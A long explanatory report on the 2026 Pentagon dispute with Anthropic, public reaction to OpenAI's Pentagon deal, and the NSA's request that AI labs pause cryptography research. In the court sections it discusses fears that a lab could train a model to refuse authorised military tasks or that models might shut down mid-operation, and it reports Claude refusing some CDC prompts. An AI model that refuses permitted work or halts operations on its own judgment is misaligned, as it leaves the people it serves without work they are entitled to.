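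Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed that such models make too many mistakes to control weapons but wasn't inclined to praise Amodei. "He caused this mess," she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. She blamed the company for using hype to persuade the government to rely on the technology, and blamed the Pentagon equally for dismissing the people who could have advised against it.

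### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, denied it a fair hearing and misused the supply chain law. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

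By then, the government had narrowed its case. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic then produced evidence in court that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence and instead cited the risk that the company would "poison" a future version.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed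 briefs supporting Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) noted in its own brief that nobody had filed one for the government.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

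A sudden shutdown seems unlikely on the evidence before Lin, since Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model. The fear about design is more plausible, because training determines what a model refuses. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and any other lab could also train a model to refuse. Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May that such a model is "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

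The two rulings leave the Pentagon free to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. The full court has reversed three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018, so Morse expects that it will probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

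### Intelligence agencies since the dispute

The NSA kept using Anthropic's models. In April, two unnamed sources said it was using Mythos Preview, then the company's most powerful model, even though its parent department called Anthropic a supply chain risk (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That month White House officials were also negotiating wider government access, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Lin saw this as further evidence that the government did not really regard the company as a saboteur.

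Neither side has published the terms of the NSA's access. Anthropic's older exceptions for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations would cover much of the reported work, such as looking for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. The public does not know whether the two red lines still apply, and the Pentagon has not explained how the NSA's use fits with the designation it is still defending in court.

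As of early December, OpenAI had announced no agreement to serve the NSA. The agency may still handle OpenAI's models, because it helps the government test unreleased models and OpenAI's exclusion covers the use of its services. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, Defense One reported. Testing a model for dangers also shows the agency what the model can do for spies, so the exclusion is more likely to keep OpenAI's products out of the NSA's daily work than to prevent the agency from gaining access to its models.

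### What could make the limits believable

OpenAI published excerpts from its Pentagon contract, and within days it got the original clauses changed after outsiders noticed that they did not cover purchased data. But readers can't check whether an unpublished clause creates an exception. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's military terms came out because the company went to court.

OpenAI has a better claim to technical control than Anthropic. It says that the Pentagon reaches its models only through the cloud, and that it runs and updates its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers that flag or block forbidden requests. Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its written limits are weaker than Anthropic's but easier to enforce.

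A classifier can assess only the input it receives. Suppose an analyst uploads a list of phone locations and asks which phones visited three addresses. The classifier can't determine whether the owners are Americans, whether the data came from a broker or whether a judge approved the search. Providing the model through the cloud makes it hard to run inside a drone that has lost its connection, but it could still help choose targets for other weapons. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was a rival with a grievance, but he also knew from experience how little a supplier can see inside classified systems.

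Filters that reassure the public may also alarm the Pentagon. Hegseth's department justified blacklisting Anthropic partly by saying it feared the company would alter its model to suit the company's own moral views. OpenAI openly keeps the power to change what its system blocks. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a future defence secretary in a dispute with OpenAI could probably cite that power against the company.

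OpenAI also promises that employees with security clearances, including safety researchers, will be "in the loop". They can see uses hidden from everyone outside the classified system, and could warn the company's managers. It is unclear from the phrase whether they review individual requests or can stop one. They couldn't lawfully describe a classified abuse to the public, so outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI to act on the employees' warnings.

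It could then terminate the contract, as it says it may if the Pentagon breaks the terms. That threat became less credible on 27 February, when the government showed what it might do to a supplier that refused its demands. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026, if the measures stood. It accepted a serious risk by refusing, which is strong evidence that it will keep these two promises under pressure. The refusal isn't evidence that it will keep its other limits on military use, most of which it had offered to drop.

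Courts can punish retaliation against a company, as Lin did, but they are less useful to the people the contracts are supposed to protect. If the Pentagon wrongly monitored an American with OpenAI's model, she would first have to find out, and then she would struggle to enforce the agreement because she is not a party to it.

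## How users responded to the Pentagon agreement

Many Americans deleted ChatGPT on the weekend after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how many people install, use and delete apps, published figures within days. They show what people did as well as what they said. No one has similar data on the response to Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board.

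### The first weekend

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates for the United States. Each figure below is a change from the day before, and a dash marks a day with no published figure.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: deletions | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT: one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |
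| ChatGPT: downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT: daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude: downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude: daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

A 295% rise means that about four people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday for every one who did on Friday. We can't calculate what share of users left, because Sensor Tower did not publish the number of deletions. If, to use invented figures, an app had 100 million American users and 100,000 of them deleted it on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring that to 395,000, still less than half of one per cent of users. The jump was still far from normal, since daily deletions from Saturday to Tuesday averaged three times their level over the previous month.

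One-star reviews of ChatGPT started from an even smaller base. They rose almost ninefold on Saturday, doubled on Sunday and rose another 480% on Monday, to just over 5,000 that day. Friday's total must therefore have been about 50. A few widely shared posts could produce such an increase.

ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 17% over the two days, but the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Some fall is likely at any weekend because many people use chatbots for work or school. Lee also reports that website visits on Sunday were 17% below the previous week's, but that comparison is with Monday 23 February, so the weekend probably explains much of that fall too. Downloads rose on Friday, then fell on Saturday to about 1% below Thursday's level.

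Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier. The chart reflects recent downloads, so an app can lead it with far fewer users than its rivals. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times Claude's. On Monday, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% worldwide and Claude's rose 10%. If the 60 to 1 ratio also held for daily users, ChatGPT added about 18 times as many people that day as Claude, though many were presumably returning after the weekend.

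### Why people left, and why they chose Claude

The agreement very likely caused the jump in deletions, given the timing. Claude's rise had more causes and started earlier. According to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and stayed in the top ten afterwards. The Pentagon dispute then kept Claude in the news for a week. Its downloads were already jumping on Friday, when the main story was Anthropic's refusal rather than OpenAI's deal. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also grew faster than usual, by 9% instead of 2%.

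Anthropic had also recently released a feature that imports the "memory" another chatbot has built up about a user. This made switching easier, but it doesn't explain why users left ChatGPT that Saturday.

Party politics probably influenced how users responded, and some of those who deleted ChatGPT may have been protesting against the Trump administration more than against anything in the contract. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people leaving ChatGPT cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund. Change Research described the dispute to 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Pete Hegseth. Democrats backed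 Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

It is also unclear whether people objected to spying or to war. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) of 1,976 American adults on 25 February found that 53% were "very concerned" about the government using AI for mass surveillance of citizens and 54% about weapons that choose their own targets. A poll of 1,251 likely voters for Demand Progress (2026), a group that campaigns against surveillance, found a larger difference. Two-thirds said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data, while 53% said the same about military operations.

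On 2 March, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. If fear of those agencies had been the main cause of deletions, and users had heard and believed the announcement, deletions should have fallen. They rose 8% the next day, and Huang's *State of AI 2026* (2026), Sensor Tower's June report, puts the weekly peak at 9–15 March, about 200% above average. Anger at the military contract fits this better than fear of the NSA, but this is a rough test because many users may never have learned of the exclusion.

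### How long the effect lasted

Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports further Sensor Tower estimates that deletions were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April. But ChatGPT had also grown, from over 400 million weekly users in early 2025 to 900 million in February 2026. With 2.25 times as many users, we would expect 125% more deletions even if nobody's opinion had changed. The comparison is rough, since US growth may have differed from growth elsewhere, but it suggests that the surge in deletions had largely ended by April.

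Claude's gains lasted longer. It had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but its share of the American market reached nearly 14% in May, up from 4.4% a year before. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's share of daily users among seven leading apps rose from roughly 4% in February to 10% in March. Many newcomers were willing to pay. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* (2026) reports that 13% of Claude's users had a subscription in May, the highest rate of any major assistant.

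ChatGPT lost share in the same months, but its decline began well before the agreement. Apptopia put its share of daily users at 38.7% in March, down from almost 52% six months earlier, an average loss of about two points a month. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) gives 42% for February, which would make March's loss about three points, only a little worse than usual. Rivals were already catching up for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by almost 6% in December while visits to Gemini's rose by 28%.

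ChatGPT's total number of users kept growing and passed a billion monthly users in May. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, up 200 million in two months. Growth had been slower before that, with a gain of only about 100 million weekly users between February and early September. Lost trust may have contributed to the slower growth, but OpenAI had already missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

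OpenAI's subscriptions grew faster, from more than 50 million individual subscribers in February to more than 100 million paying users by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The December figure may include business users, whom OpenAI counted separately in February at 9 million, but even if it does, the total rose by about two-thirds.

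### The QuitGPT campaign

The boycott campaign QuitGPT began before the Pentagon agreement. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes two early grievances: Brockman's donation, and the fact that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, used an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. At that point organisers claimed 17,000 pledges to cancel subscriptions. They later claimed 700,000, which Tom's Guide could not verify (*700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, 2026).

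After the agreement, the organisers' claim rose to 2.5 million, but they were now using a broader count. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the total included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or merely shared news of the boycott. By May a newsletter article, *Raving Against the Machine*, credited the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. That would have been about 8% of OpenAI's individual subscribers, which is hard to believe given that the 2.5 million claimed in March included people who had only shared the news.

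Even a very large boycott by mostly free users would cost OpenAI little. Alberto imagined ten million people leaving, 5% of whom had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is about 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

The campaign was still active in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as a youth-led movement worried about OpenAI's power and ambitions as the company prepared to go public. Its organisers then turned to the midterm elections. On QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* website, they asked candidates to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman helped create, and said more than 50 groups had joined them. People could join QuitGPT over campaign money, deportations, surveillance or weapons, so its support is poor evidence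 of how users viewed the Pentagon contract in particular.

### Business customers and staff

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate payment cards, publishes the share of its business customers that pay for each lab's products.

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | about 35% | 24.4% |
| March | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April | 32.3% | 34.4% |

OpenAI's share of businesses fell by 1.5 points in February, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool" and connected this with the backlash over the Pentagon deal. That explanation doesn't fit the February fall, because OpenAI reached the deal on the 27th. In March, when deletions of OpenAI's app peaked, its share hardly changed.

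The backlash could still have contributed to the fall in April, since companies take time to change suppliers. But Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers had been growing for a year, from one in 25 to nearly one in four by February. In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), Kharazian didn't expect Anthropic's lead to be secure, because Claude had outages and rising costs, and OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply.

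Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* says that businesses also "shrugged it off" when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the label evidently did not persuade them that the company's products were unsafe.

The employees who criticised the deal may have influenced OpenAI more than its customers did, because a lab can replace a free user much more easily than an experienced researcher. But the deletions and the staff criticism came at the same time, so outsiders can't tell which led Sam Altman to reopen the contract.

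### An experiment on who may see the conversations

Users in March were reacting to a company's conduct, since the agreement did not give the Pentagon their ChatGPT conversations. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how people feel about having their conversations shared in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT and showed each one 30 short scenarios in which someone received the respondent's ChatGPT conversations.

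The researchers randomly varied seven details: who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user knew or consented, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether a filter had removed identifying information. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate each one's effect.

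| Change in the story | Effect on appropriateness | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| A government agency receives the data, not a hospital | −0.23 | +0.69 |
| The purpose is fighting terrorism, not improving the user's experience | −1.41 | +0.50 |
| The user is not told, instead of being asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Identifying information is left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |

The effects of the government agency and of fighting terrorism are too small to distinguish from zero. The standard error for the agency is about 1.1 points, so the data fit anything from a fall in appropriateness of 2.4 points to a rise of 1.9. Concern was not clearly higher when the recipient was in China rather than the United States. Respondents disliked the sharing whoever received the data, with average appropriateness of only 37.6 and average concern of 67.3 across all the stories.

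The study may understate the effect of an intelligence agency's involvement. Its stories refer to "a government agency," which could be a health department, and its estimate averages over every purpose from terrorism to advertising. The researchers did not test whether combining an agency with a counter-terrorism purpose had an effect beyond that of each separately. Participants may also have stopped noticing details by their twentieth story, which would shrink every effect. Even collecting the data without telling the person lowered appropriateness ratings by only about four points.

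Consent still had the clearest effect, but a lab that obeys a secret order under Section 702 cannot ask its users or tell them.

### What the polls asked

The 2026 polls are mostly about government power over AI companies or surveillance in general. Few cover chatbot users' views on government access to their own conversations, and the answers depend on how the question is worded.

Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Of those surveyed, 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", while 24% said it should. Asked how much they trusted the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them, 61% chose "not too much" or "no trust at all"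 and 26% chose a fair amount or more.

The same poll asked what the government should do if an AI company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The most popular answer, at 41%, was to negotiate limits, while 12% would force the company to allow those uses, 16% would ban it from doing business in the country, and 31% were unsure. In Morning Consult's February survey, which offered a simpler choice, 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict such uses and 29% wanted them to give the military full access. Support for the company looks larger when respondents cannot choose a compromise.

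YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 adult citizens in June. Sixty-two percent thought technology companies had a greater duty to protect customers' privacy than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, while 20% thought the reverse. Almost 80% supported requiring online platforms to tell users when government agencies request their data. A quarter said they had held back a post or message because they feared the government might be monitoring it. None of the published questions mentioned chatbots.

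### Why worried people keep using chatbots

Tran and colleagues found that 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and that respondents on average doubted their own would stay private. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health, 35% had asked about personal finances, and 27% had asked it for mental health support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it worsened.

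Part of the gap comes from comparing different people. A national poll includes many people who never use a chatbot, and whose worries therefore can't reduce chatbot use. But the same person can also be worried and enthusiastic. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. They found that 77% felt enthusiastic about chatbots' benefits and 70% worried about their risks. Those figures total 147%, so at least 47% must have felt both.

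Using a chatbot while distrusting it can be reasonable. The user gets immediate help with a medical question, while the chance that an agency will read her words is small, and she would probably never know if it did. Many people also knew little about the dispute. In Morning Consult's February survey, taken while the dispute was public but before the deal, only 12% of respondents had heard "a lot" about it and 56% had heard little or nothing.

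Switching from ChatGPT to Claude would not have protected anyone who feared surveillance, because Anthropic must obey the same secret orders as OpenAI. The move makes more sense as a way to punish one company and reward another. Labs can infer from it that some users will act on a company's choices, though switching was easy, but they can infer less about whether those users trust any lab with their conversations.

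Fear of surveillance might change what people type into chatbots, as it seems to have changed what they searched for after Snowden's leaks. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of chatbots since the Pentagon deal. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have it, which is evidence against a general retreat. But those figures would still count a user as more engaged if she asked for more recipes and holiday plans but stopped mentioning her immigration status or her politics.

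## The NSA's request that AI companies pause cryptography research

In autumn 2026, according to several news organisations, the NSA privately asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to pause their research on breaking encryption with AI. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the two labs had told the US government. The NSA, which reads foreign messages, therefore heard of the weaknesses before the people who relied on that encryption. By contrast, OpenAI had announced and partly published the contract that prompted many of the ChatGPT deletions that March.

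### What happened, and who has confirmed it

The fullest account is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists the earlier reports: The Information on OpenAI's pause, the New York Times on the NSA's request, and Axios on the labs' private talks with officials.

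| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Labs and officials begin private talks | Axios |
| October | Anthropic pauses | One of Reuters' unnamed sources |
| November | Google pauses | Reuters' unnamed sources |
| By 30 November | OpenAI pauses | The Information, then Reuters' unnamed sources |
| 2 December | US agencies warn of weaknesses | The agencies, publicly |
| 3 December | News breaks that the NSA asked for the pauses | The New York Times, citing unnamed people |
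| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the discoveries | The two labs, publicly |
| 6 December | News breaks of Google's pause and of possible new rules | Reuters' unnamed sources |

The labs have confirmed the discoveries but not the pauses. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately and promptly reported them, but the companies did not mention a request to stop.

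The NSA very probably made the request. Two large news organisations reported it, and the agency did not deny it when it described its work with AI companies on 8 December. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Sam Altman also came close to confirming the request when he told a podcast that the government had correctly taken it upon itself to decide "who sees what when" in such research.

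The details are less certain. Reuters and the Times may have spoken to some of the same people. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the order to just before the public warning, which doesn't fit a pause at Anthropic in October unless the NSA asked more than once. On 30 November, Anthropic also published new papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It may have finished them before the pause, or the pause may have covered only encryption now in use.

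"Pause" may also be too strong a word. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA wanted the labs to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

### Two notices on one day

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that the labs' discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

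The same day, the NSA issued a second notice with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in question. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) presents the two notices together.

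The two notices can both be true. The first, which also covered quantum computers, was for people whose secrets have to last. A spy can store an encrypted diplomatic cable today and read it when a better attack arrives, so an attack that becomes practical in five years already threatens a message that must stay secret for twenty. The second notice was about immediate danger to everyone. Still, a company that read only the first would have had a very different idea of how fast to act from one that read only the second. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts were soon urging calm.

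Neither notice named the affected algorithms. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, took the statement to refer to the published lattice papers, not the secret findings. Soghoian also complained that academic cryptographers who knew more had apparently promised secrecy, which left the public with hints from people who might not have inside knowledge.

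The best hints concerned elliptic curves. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators in its technical guidance to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the guidance that curves with 256-bit numbers were probably broken or much weaker than believed. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack would not be urgent without news of a better quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, the most common of NIST's curves, was "broken".

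Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack takes less work than expected, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks. The labs have not published a step count. VandeHei wrote that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, which sounds closer to the 2⁸⁰ case than the 2¹⁰⁰ case.

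### Who learns of a weakness first

Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker and waits for a fix before publishing. Nobody owns the mathematics that everyone uses, so someone who finds a flaw in it has to choose whom to tell. Anthropic and OpenAI told a government whose main experts on codes also break them. Wheatley reported that Soghoian told Reuters outsiders can't tell whether "the sword or the shield" is making the NSA's decisions.

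If Anthropic paused in October at the NSA's request, the agency knew about the company's work at least a month before the public warning. In that time, it could have tried the attack on messages it had already stored. Rules that Snowden leaked let the NSA keep encrypted messages for as long as they might be useful to codebreakers. There is no evidence that the agency used the labs' findings in this way. But a foreign ministry assessing its exposure would want to know how long the NSA had the information. The labs have said they will not publish "exact discovery timelines", and they have a respectable reason, since a rival could use the dates to guess how hard the search had been.

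Soghoian asks whether the NSA had known of the weaknesses for years. He argues that if it had, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration. Spy agencies have been ahead of academics before. The designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis long before academics did, and mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. In 2015 the NSA dropped 256-bit curves from its recommended methods for classified systems and kept the larger 384-bit curves. That could be a sign of hidden knowledge, but larger keys are also an ordinary precaution.

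The main evidence on the other side comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He is well placed to know what cryptographers outside the agencies knew. But his centre belongs to GCHQ, and he could hardly have announced that British or American codebreakers had already made the discovery.

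The 2015 change also weakens the common reassurance that the NSA would never leave a vulnerability unfixed because it would expose American secrets. If the weakness affects only 256-bit curves, keeping it secret would have put banks and browsers at more risk than the agency's own classified networks.

### How Washington usually decides whether to disclose a flaw

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a security flaw secret or disclose it so it can be fixed. The White House revived the process in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed, a bug that exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the world's websites. Bloomberg had reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it, which the agency denied.

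Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies in the process, among them the CIA and the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. They have five working days to say whether they agree with the finder's recommendation. If they don't, a board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Its members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, whether the maker can repair it and how much intelligence the flaw could yield. If they choose disclosure, the maker is normally told within seven working days. The board reconsiders each year the flaws it has kept secret.

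The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it found in American-made or American-used products. The percentage doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were. The agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for over five years, until thieves obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. Other attackers built the tool into WannaCry, a malicious program that disabled computers in British hospitals.

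Soghoian thinks the process is tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The charter also lets agencies keep flaws secret if they learned about them under confidentiality agreements with private partners, and this exception might apply to a report from a lab.

In this case the labs made the discovery, so they could have disclosed it publicly without asking the board. They described "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government. That consultation did roughly what the equities process is supposed to do, but without its published criteria or any assurance that civilian departments had a say.

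### The rules the NSA is considering

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shown AI companies three proposals. People doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry would need US security clearances. The companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking result. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

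Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and the labs employ cryptographers from many countries. One source warned that some of these cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if the government classified it. A lab would then have to seek exemptions or move the research to American staff.

The limits on customers are partly in place. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on common encryption. But a bank's engineer checking whether her system is secure asks many of the same questions as an attacker. If the model refuses both, she loses a good way to test it, while the attacker can switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

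Requiring labs to show their findings to the NSA first would do the most damage to trust abroad. Today a lab can tell NIST, a browser maker or a foreign cyber agency at the same time as the NSA. Under the rule as Reuters describes it, a lab that found a flaw in a cipher protecting Brazilian ministries would have to show it to the NSA before warning Brazil. The rule would be easier to accept if the government promised to warn everyone within a set period, similar to the 90 days that Google's security researchers usually give software makers before publishing.

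### Buying time

The main argument for the arrangement is that replacing encryption takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027. Most hospitals and ministries will need longer than these two companies, which are among the richest in technology. Publishing the attack at once would have let criminals and spies use it against everyone who hadn't finished switching.

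Research can also leak before anyone publishes it. American officials' fear of Chinese theft is easier to understand because the labs are responsible for their own security, as VandeHei pointed out. If a lab stops looking for attacks, it will hold fewer that someone else could steal.

Altman called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. He has commercial reasons to please the government, but his argument has some merit, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide when to make a weakness in banks' security public.

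The NSA also urged people to repair the weakness. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit it would have preferred them to keep their old encryption. VandeHei adds that the NSA issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, calls such a warning "quite rare". This is real evidence that the agency's defensive side prevailed, and it contrasts sharply with the agency's conduct over Dual EC. The evidence would be stronger if the NSA had been able to keep the weakness secret, but by December at least two labs knew, other companies had received briefings, and rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were spreading online.

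### Whether anyone can keep mathematics secret

Critics reply that a pause in America does not bind anyone else. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian said. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, favoured careful disclosure but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI objected indirectly to the policy by citing her in their joint statement, though both were reportedly following it.

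The labs' own account supports them. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could do the same. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese lab were 90 days behind where Anthropic stood on 1 October, it would reach that point by the end of December, but Anthropic may not finish its migration until June. The Chinese lab would also have to look in the right place and use enough computing power. But the public warning revealed that there was something to find, and Valsorda quickly narrowed down where.

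A pause also stops the search for flaws in the replacements. The world is being urged to adopt a few newer standards, and AI models have become some of the best tools for testing them. In their joint statement, the labs wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) likewise argues that limits on finding flaws would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro works for ITIF, the think tank that overestimated the losses from PRISM, but this argument doesn't depend on a forecast.

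The arguments for withholding a method are much better than those for halting research. Keeping a working attack secret for some months gives defenders time even if rivals eventually find it. Stopping the research gains them little time if China continues, and it may leave a flaw in the new standards for someone else to find. The risk of theft is the best reason to stop anyway, but better security at the labs would address it with less disruption. One of Reuters' two sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and both reported frustration among researchers.

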